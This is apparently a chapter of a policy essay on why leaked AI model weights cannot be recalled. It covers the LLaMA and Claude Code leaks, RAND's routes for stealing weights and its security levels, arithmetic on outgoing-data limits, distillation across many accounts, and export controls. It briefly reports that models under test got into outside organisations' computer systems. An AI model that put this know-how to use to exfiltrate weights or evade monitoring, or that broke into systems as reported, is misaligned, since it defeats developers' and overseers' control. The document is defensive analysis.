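To recall a model, somebody would have to find every copy, including those on disconnected drives, have legal power over each holder in every country, and verify that the holders deleted their copies. A holder can show an inspector an empty disk but can't prove that no other copy exists. If 99% of 1,000 holders complied, ten would still have the model, and any of them could distribute it again. The search would also have to include quantized and fine-tuned versions, whose file hashes differ from the original's.

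Carmakers can recall faulty cars because they have records of the owners and most owners want the repair. But someone who downloaded a model to misuse it wants to keep the feature that worries its developer.

For the same reason, later fixes don't reach everyone. The provider of a hosted model can correct a flaw for all its users, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version. Tse and colleagues note that the fix works only where people choose to adopt it. A company that has built a product on the old version may be slow to update, and a criminal won't update at all. The provider's later fixes wouldn't reach a stolen copy of a hosted model either.

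### The comparison with enriched uranium

Governments have decades of experience controlling enriched uranium, a scarce physical material that inspectors can measure. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that bombs need, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its inspectors weigh the material, check the weights against a plant's records and seal containers.

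Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original untouched, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The thief can then give away any number of copies and still have the model. By contrast, a thief who takes 5 kilograms of material from a plant leaves it with less than its records show, and has less left after giving some to an accomplice.

AI hardware is a better comparison for uranium than model weights are. Advanced AI chips are scarce, physical and countable, and export law can treat them much like other controlled goods. Weights are closer to a bomb's design, which is also easy to copy but useless without the material. The comparison therefore supports control more strongly for a model that needs a lot of hardware, such as Kimi K3, than for one that runs on a gaming card.

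### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA Timeline*, an extract from an internal Google document, records that Meta published the code but not the weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta decided on applications case by case and did not allow commercial use.

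On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link spread quickly, and one person proposed adding it to Meta's GitHub page, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described his download to The Verge in an interview that he posted online under the name shawwn. His torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, apparently included by accident. The link still worked, and the models downloaded directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes at that speed.

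Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data. After 90 minutes, his download script was fetching the models from there. He guessed that thousands of people used it.

Presser thought Meta could probably find out who had leaked the models, because each applicant seemed to get a different link. Identifying the leaker might deter the next applicant, but it couldn't recall the copies already made.

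Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023). Meanwhile, it started asking websites to remove the models. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly warned users not to upload the weights.

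In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's project, "llama-dl". GitHub disabled the project's *repository* (the folder holding its files and their history) and its *forks* (copies made by other users), 403 repositories in total. By then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days, and the removals did nothing to stop it.

Developers soon built on LLaMA. A leaked Google memo published by SemiAnalysis described an outpouring of new work, with only days between major developments. The Stanford group released Alpaca that same month, and researchers from four American universities followed with Vicuna, another chatbot. TheSequence's *The LLama Effect* greatly overstated Vicuna's performance when it said the chatbot matched GPT-4, since even the later Guanaco finished far behind GPT-4 in a tournament run by Guanaco's developers.

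It is harder to say how much of this work depended on the leak. Meta was approving university researchers for access, so they might have built the same chatbots without the leak, but hobbyists had no such route. People with a leaked copy may miss the developer's fixes, but they can still use fixes that other users publish. Presser, for example, found that Meta's sample program gave poor results because badly chosen settings made the model repeat itself, and he published a corrected version.

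In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the models would spread and appeared to have done little to prevent misuse. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had chosen them, and whether it had considered alternatives such as offering access through its own computers. The senators warned of spam, fraud and malicious software, but their examples of what people had actually done with LLaMA were Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford had taken down after it gave false and troubling answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder.

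These are weak examples of harm, and in July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak is therefore good evidence that, within days, a model people want spreads too widely to be recalled, but it is not good evidence that LLaMA was dangerous.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, discovered that Anthropic had mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and announced it on X. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public website where developers download software. Companies usually publish such programs in a compressed form that is very hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the original code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive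 held about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny explained that the release process had a few manual steps and staff had done one incorrectly. A single faulty update published everything, without any attacker being involved.

The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, which remained on Anthropic's computers. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the code was for the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, lets it use other programs and limits what it does. Anyone who ran the leaked program still had to connect it to a model.

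But the code did give away trade secrets. Competitors could study how the tool worked and which unreleased features Anthropic had built. Kilo, which sells a competing tool, reports in *Claude Code Source Leak* that the code also guarded against distillation by inserting fake tool descriptions into the model's instructions, to spoil the data of anyone recording its traffic. Such tricks work less well once people know about them, and people still know about them after the code is removed from websites.

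Within hours, users had put copies on GitHub, though reported counts vary widely. *Inside Claude Code* says users forked the code more than 40,000 times, while Kilo gives 82,000 forks for the main copy alone. The most reliable figure comes from GitHub's published notice, which APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes as covering an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". That figure counts only the repositories GitHub disabled, including some without any leaked code, and leaves out copies that people had saved on their own computers.

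GitHub acted under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove material. A website that removes it quickly is protected from being sued over what its users posted, so it has good reason to act before a court has looked at the claim. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the owner would normally have to name each fork, because forks can differ from the original. But GitHub has disabled entire networks of more than 100 repositories when the owner said that all or most of the forks broke the law to the same extent. It had done so with the 403 LLaMA repositories, and with 438 repositories after Anthropic (2025) sent a notice over an earlier leak of Claude Code.

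In 2026 this approach removed far too much. GitHub also disabled forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a short set of instructions. Cherny said this was unintentional. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that within hours Anthropic reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, and the others could be restored. (The 8,100 in the title refers to repositories, not notices.) The final request covered about 1.2% of the repositories that GitHub had first disabled. It isn't clear how many of the rest contained leaked code.

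A reader commenting on Kilo's article said the code was still available through Anthropic's own public repository, because someone had submitted it there as a proposed change. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the reader warned that such copies could be fake or altered.

Rewriting the code also kept it available despite the takedowns, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in a different programming language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, received about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub, which Jenkins says made it the fastest-growing repository in the site's history. A version in another language, Rust, followed.

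Copyright protects how a program is written, not the ideas behind it, so a real rewrite may be legal. Jenkins doubts that Claw-Code is legal, since it may count as an adaptation of Claude Code. But Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US law may not protect AI-produced work without enough human authorship. No court had decided either question when Jenkins wrote, and Claw-Code was still online a month after the leak.

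A model's weights are numbers with no readable meaning, so nobody can rewrite them in another language. But merging, quantization and fine-tuning all produce new files that keep most of the original's abilities, and distillation can reproduce some of those abilities without any of the original numbers. Whether copyright covers weights is also disputed, because an algorithm produced them. A company that relies on takedowns to contain a leaked model would therefore face many of the same problems, with a weaker legal claim.

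### What large hosts can achieve

Both leaks support the premise that nobody can recall a popular file. But most people get models from a few large websites, which can remove them, rather than from torrents on 4chan. If removal stops enough people, calling the spread of models "uncontrollable" is an overstatement.

GitHub made this point in a comment to the NTIA. It wrote that even for material anyone can access online, "the default state is obscurity", and that whether many people find a model depends on websites that help it spread. GitHub is one of those websites and opposed government restrictions in the same comment, so it had an interest in presenting the websites' own rules as useful. But other evidence supports the point. All the downloads of celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from one website, Civitai, so its decisions affected a large share of the supply.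 After the Claude Code takedown, PiunikaWeb found that direct copies had become harder to find.

The LLaMA leak gives a rough idea of how much removal can slow access. Downloading all four models took about 18 minutes with Meta's link and more than 16 hours with the torrent, so closing the link made access over 50 times slower. That delay would put off someone merely curious. But it lasted only until Presser finished his copy, and after that his followers didn't need his skill or persistence.

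Removal may work better for the largest models. The NTIA suggests that model size affects how well takedown requests work, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A hosting company that offers Kimi K3 to the public is easy to identify and locate, has a business to protect, and can stop offering the model if a court orders it to. A customer who rents bare servers and loads the files privately is much harder to notice.

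The available evidence shows that removing a file from a large website makes it harder to get, but not how much removal reduces its use. To find out how many people give up, researchers would need to count downloads before and after a removal, including those from torrents and private exchanges, which no website can track.

A determined user needs only one working copy and can spend days looking for it. Websites often recognise banned files by their fingerprints, but an adapted model has a different fingerprint, so someone has to examine it or notice its description to identify it. Different websites also follow different laws. Searching carries some risk. Kilo reports that attackers published fake software packages to trick developers who were trying to build the leaked Claude Code. Users who don't check a file against a fingerprint from a trustworthy source may install malicious software.

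Removing copies can therefore hinder people who follow the rules more than those who do not. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that the LLaMA leak had left the model in "the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Only researchers and companies that respected Meta's licence had to wait for approval.

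Whether removal is worth doing depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Thousands of casual users each do some of the damage from sexual deepfakes, so a website that turns most of them away prevents harm even if the files survive elsewhere. Turning away casual users does very little to prevent an attack that one skilled group could carry out with a single copy.

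## Keeping the first copy from leaving the developer

Once a model has spread, nobody can take it back, so a developer who wants to keep a model closed has to stop the first copy from getting out. Because a single theft is enough, the developer has to protect the weights on every machine that stores or runs them, for as long as the model could be dangerous.

An attacker may get in through a system far from where the weights are stored. According to RAND, a breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. A developer can also leak files by accident, as when a faulty release step published the source code of Claude Code.

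### The routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, grouped into nine classes. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

| Class | Example | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in the company's software | 4 |
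| Misusing logins | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | 4 |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the login system itself | 4 |
| Going around the main defences | Finding a second, less protected copy | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | Distillation | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretapping | 3 |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre | 7 |
| Supply chain | Compromising a supplier's software or equipment | 3 |
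| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | 5 |

Strong defences in one class do not make up for weak ones in another. Excellent encryption doesn't help if an employee with legitimate access takes a bribe. Suppose that a company blocks each of the 38 routes with a probability of 99%, and that any one of them would be enough to reach the weights. The chance that all of them hold is

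0.99³⁸ ≈ 68%,

so a thief who tries every route has almost a one in three chance of success. The 99% is invented, and real thefts usually combine several routes, which makes them harder than this. But real attackers can also try again next month.

Each independent layer of defence that a thief has to get through makes theft less likely. If each layer fails 10% of the time, two layers let through one attempt in a hundred and four let through one in ten thousand. Real layers are rarely independent, though, because the same administrator or software often controls more than one.

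### The five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker a company at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, standard security products | not specified |
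| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, constant monitoring | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

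Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much a state wants the model. Level 4 guards against institutions that can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. Level 5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach, and some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed. Others have since started on this work, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out level 5 as requirements for AI data centres.

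The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. A company's level therefore shows which precautions it has taken much more reliably than it shows who could get past them.

### Where the leading developers stand

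On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). By RAND's definitions, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully met even level 3, and that this was well below what was needed to stop a state like China.

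Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not confirm the report.

Outside reviewers can miss defences that a company keeps secret, but they can also miss flaws. Anthropic's own statements also support the rating. Faisal writes that in an August risk report, the company called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no other leading developer met that standard either.

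Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes security meant to protect model weights from attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic had never claimed that it could stop states. ("AI Safety Levels" are Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's.) The December rating is thus close to what Anthropic set out to achieve in May 2025, but its models have become far more capable since then.

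Other outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. These estimates probably draw on much of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

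Hardly any of this evidence comes from actual thefts. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A smaller failure came to light in April 2026, when someone tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had obtained an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic closed it the day it found out. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. The incident is mainly evidence of weak detection,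 since Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider.

A model stolen by a state would not necessarily spread widely. The government would have the hardware to run it and good reason to keep it secret, while a criminal group or an angry employee might sell or publish it. Level 3 is aimed at criminal groups and employees, so it may prevent more public leaks than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. However, a state's copy can also leak. Several US intelligence agencies are on RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

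The threat now comes from AI models as well as people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both acknowledge incidents, which became public in July 2026, in which models under test got into outside organisations' computer systems. An AI company's own models already work inside its network, as its employees do, so its defences against insiders have to cover the models too.

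### The main defences

A developer can make a leak less likely by letting fewer employees copy the weights. Suppose one employee in a thousand would sell them for enough money. The chance that at least one person with access would sell is 63% if a thousand employees have access and 2% if only twenty do. Some of the experts in RAND's study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical, because many researchers need to work with the model every day.

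Restricted software resolves part of this dispute. Researchers have to use the weights to run experiments, but they rarely have to read the whole file. The company can give them a program that accepts instructions and returns results but has no command for copying the weights. The company can also require a second person to approve sensitive actions, as Anthropic does, so that a thief would have to win over two people.

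A company can encrypt a model's weights wherever it stores them and whenever it sends them between machines. Someone who steals a disk then gets nothing useful without the key. But a chip can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An attacker who controls the computer may then be able to read them from its memory.

*Confidential computing* is meant to protect data while it is in use. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, which even the machine's administrator can't read. The company's key system releases the key only after the chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use with large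 models. It also can't stop the weights from leaking through a flaw in the approved software.

**Limits on outgoing data.** The weights of a leading model are very large, and a company can use this against a thief. Suppose that a model takes up 1 terabyte and that the only connection out of the secure area carries at most 100 kilobytes per second. Sending out the whole file would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

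Without the limit, an office connection of 1 gigabit per second would carry the same file in just over two hours. The limit works even if the thief has defeated every other digital defence, as long as the thief can't switch it off. That is why RAND's level 4 requires hardware to enforce it.

The 116 days help only if somebody notices the theft in that time. Skilled groups that break into a network usually stay there for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. A thief could also shrink the file first by quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4, which would reduce the 116 days to 29 but make the model somewhat worse. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the company still needs guards and searches.

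### Why customers make the limits hard to set

A company could set the limit on outgoing data close to zero if it never let its model answer anyone. But if it sells access, the answers have to leave its computers, and the amount of outgoing data grows with the number of customers.

A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes. If a customer receives 50 tokens per second, the answer uses 200 bytes per second, so a connection of 100 kilobytes per second can serve

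100,000 ÷ 200 = 500 customers at a time.

A service with a million simultaneous customers needs to send 200 megabytes per second, enough to transfer a terabyte of model weights in 83 minutes. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need less than six days, and the extra data might look like an ordinary change in demand.

The company can set a separate limit for each server, but every server that runs the model has access to the same weights, so a thief who controlled many servers could take a different part of the file from each. The company also sometimes needs to move the entire file, for example to open a new data centre. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, which a thief can try to abuse.

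The experts in RAND's study argued heatedly about these limits. Some said the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, a model seems easiest to protect before it goes on sale, because strict limits are practical while a small research team is testing it but much less so once it serves millions of people.

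### The cost of going higher

Rosen said that better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. RAND says that companies must sacrifice much more productivity and convenience for level 4 than for the levels below it, and that some of the changes for level 5 could take years. At level 5, a company would have to leave a serious fault in its service unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network.

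A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind competitors that don't. Much of the benefit goes to the public, which would suffer if a stolen model were misused, so companies have a reason to invest less in security than the public would want. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it. Rosen wanted the US government to share classified information about threats and lend its expertise, since a company can't easily prepare for attacks it has never heard of.

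The companies have begun to move in this direction. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive, with reference to RAND's level 4. Recommending that level is much easier than reaching it, and the December ratings are at least one level lower.

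Even level 5 would protect only the weights, not the training methods that a rival could use to make a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the main way to protect those methods is to divide up the knowledge so that few employees know a whole method. At the highest levels, they include limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would be a drastic change for people used to talking freely about their work. Much of that talk now takes place on ordinary office software. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (October 2026) that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal chat system through flaws in other companies' products.

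### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation avoids all the defences around the weights, because the copier never needs the weights. The copier sends many questions to a hosted model, the *teacher*, saves the answers, and fine-tunes another model, the *student*, on them. Companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

The student learns what the answers show, such as the teacher's style, its way of working through a problem, and the skills that the questions happened to cover. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or knowledge that the questions didn't draw on. The student also has to start from a good base model, as Alpaca's factual mistakes showed.

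A company that distils its own model has an advantage over an outsider. It can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token the teacher chose. To keep this advantage, a provider can withhold these probabilities from its customers and show them only a summary of the teacher's intermediate reasoning.

A hosted model's safeguards offer some protection, because if the teacher refuses to answer questions about weapons, the copier gets no examples of such answers. Distillation therefore transfers general skills, such as programming, more easily than abilities that the provider blocks. But the student won't learn to refuse unless the copier includes refusals in the training data, and a student that learns to program well may also get better at hacking.

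Limits on outgoing data can't prevent distillation. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 examples. If each were 5,000 tokens long, the whole set would take up

800,000 × 5,000 × 4 bytes = 16 gigabytes,

less than 2% of the size of a 1-terabyte model. It would pass through the 100-kilobyte connection in about two days. Nor would the data look suspicious, since it would consist entirely of answers that the service is supposed to send.

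In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled American models on an industrial scale, extracting abilities from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Even if a company did collect these models' answers, measuring how much they improved its own model would require training the same model without them and comparing the two. The American companies have a commercial interest in blaming their competitors' progress on copying, though this doesn't make the accusation false.

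Anthropic treats the practice as misuse. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and "illicit distillation" is one of the report's seven categories. One of the distillation cases involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, while no case in the other six categories did. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the cases to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies.

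Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive. RAND's level 3 includes a cap on how many answers one account can get and monitoring for suspicious questions. The cap is weak against a copier with many accounts. A copier who spreads 800,000 questions over a thousand accounts and 90 days asks about nine per account per day, fewer than many ordinary customers ask. The provider then has to link the accounts, for instance by noticing that they pay in the same way or ask similar questions.

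A provider can also try to spoil the copier's data, as Anthropic did with the fake tool descriptions in Claude Code, or make its model's answers less useful for training. But changing the answers can also make them worse for paying customers. A good explanation of how to solve a problem helps a customer check the result and is also the most valuable thing a student model can learn from.

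## Laws meant to limit the spread of models

A law meant to keep a model from spreading has to act on someone or something a government can reach. That can be the developer before release, a company that hosts the model, the hardware it runs on, or the person using it. The US government faced the same choice in the 1990s, when it tried to keep encryption software inside the country.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

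Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials readily approved products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all.

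In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Others posted it on online forums, and copies soon turned up abroad. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the second version, which had 128-bit keys. It was released outside the United States in 1992, and by then US export law could no longer stop even the program's further development.

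The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

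Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued over the rules in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with him that source code can be speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper review by a court. The decision never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

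From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet after telling the government where it was. Bernstein's lawsuit was only one reason for the change. American companies had been losing sales to foreign competitors, and the weak keys they were allowed to export had become embarrassing. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, had broken a message encrypted by Netscape's web browser with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

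### How far the comparison holds

Published models pose the same problem for regulators as the encryption program PGP did. Both are files that can cross borders in minutes, and the rules mainly hold back people who obey them. American export rules also can't restrict a model that Alibaba trained in China, just as they couldn't restrict the version of PGP released abroad.

Restricting the export of an encryption program such as PGP achieved little, because a competent programmer could write another from published mathematics. By contrast, only a few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, so keeping its weights private can delay others by months or longer. PGP also ran on any personal computer, while Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, which gives governments something physical to control.

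Encryption and AI models also differ in what the public gains and loses. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and online shopping and banking came to depend on it. Its main drawback was that police and spies found it harder to read messages. A model that can help somebody attack a hospital's computers does a different kind of damage, so the good results of loosening the encryption rules are poor evidence that loosening the rules would go well for every model.

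The legal comparison is even weaker. The judges in Bernstein's case emphasised that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and they did not extend their ruling to all software. A person would learn nothing from reading a model's weights, which for a 140-gigabyte model would fill about 47 million pages at 3,000 bytes a page. However, researchers do publish weights so that others can check and extend their work. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on the objections in Bernstein's case, those protections might be clear grounds for refusing a licence, a deadline for officials to decide and a quick appeal to a court.

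### US export law and the diffusion rule

Most American controls on AI technology are now based on the Export Control Reform Act. Under it, the Commerce Department can restrict the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders, as Cremean (2026) explains. A company can also "export" something by giving it to a foreign national inside the United States.

The export regulations have long exempted most software and technology that is already public. This is sensible, since a licence requirement can't keep foreigners from reading a public website. The exemption also means that a developer who publishes a model's weights normally takes them outside the regulations.

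On 13 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration announced the "Framework for AI Diffusion", the first US export rule for model weights. Most of the rule concerned chips, but a new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The rule exempted published weights and closed models trained with less computing than the largest open-weight model. Each open model trained with more computing than any before it would therefore have exempted more closed models.

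*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption because it left most open-source AI development outside the system. It did, but a licence requirement for published weights would have been almost impossible to enforce. The rule made more sense for closed weights, because a company knows when it is installing its model in a foreign data centre and can apply for a licence first. This was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

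### The directive of 12 June 2026

The next American attempt covered access to a model, even if its weights did not move. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department was worried about a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. It describes the requirement as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

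Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

The order was extremely effective at stopping use of the models, because every request to a hosted model goes through the provider's computers. One letter to one company was enough to cut off all the users, and a later decision restored their access. The order was also crude, since it took the models away from Americans it was not aimed at. If Anthropic had already known who its customers were, it could have blocked only some of them.

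If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 11 June, the same letter could have made the company take down its own download page and switch off its service. But people who had downloaded the files overnight could have kept using the model as before. To stop them, the Commerce Department would have needed their names and addresses, and a foreign government's help with those living abroad.

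The release of GLM-5.2 the next day, 13 June, came close to showing this. Anyone can download and run the model, which was made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the timing was deliberate, and Z.ai did advertise the model as free of borders. The company can't have trained it overnight, so the directive can explain the timing of the release and the advertising but not the model's existence. Cody likewise concludes that the directive was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable abilities.

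The directive was also legally doubtful. In 2009 the Commerce Department had advised that a company does not export anything merely by letting customers use its computers over the internet. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer but no part of the model. Treating that as an export stretches the meaning of the word, though the answer might contain technical information that the rules cover.

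### Chips, hosts and users

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights. But he argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", which are places that most people have to go through and that a government can supervise.

Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish research organisation in Washington, also lists the networks that link chips, advanced memory and know-how about models, and argues that closing the right chokepoints raises China's costs and delays its progress. The larger a finished model is, the more chip controls can limit its spread. They can make it harder to run Kimi K3 for thousands of users, but not to run a model that fits on a gaming card. They also do little about foreign customers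 who rent chips by the hour, unless the law requires rental companies to identify their customers.

Laws could also target the companies that host models. By September 2026 the American debate about open models had shifted to whether companies should be liable for hosting Chinese ones, according to Lawfare, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Like the takedowns of leaked files, a rule for hosts would quickly remove a model from most ordinary products but do much less to stop someone from running it on a private server.

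Laws can also target users. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in early 2025 that would have banned both the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including open models. For models that are free to download, an import ban is in effect a ban on downloading, and to enforce it the government would have to know what is on people's computers. It is easier to punish harmful uses, since fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whichever model the criminal used. But prosecution comes after the damage, and only if the police can find the person.

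### The case against controlling public models

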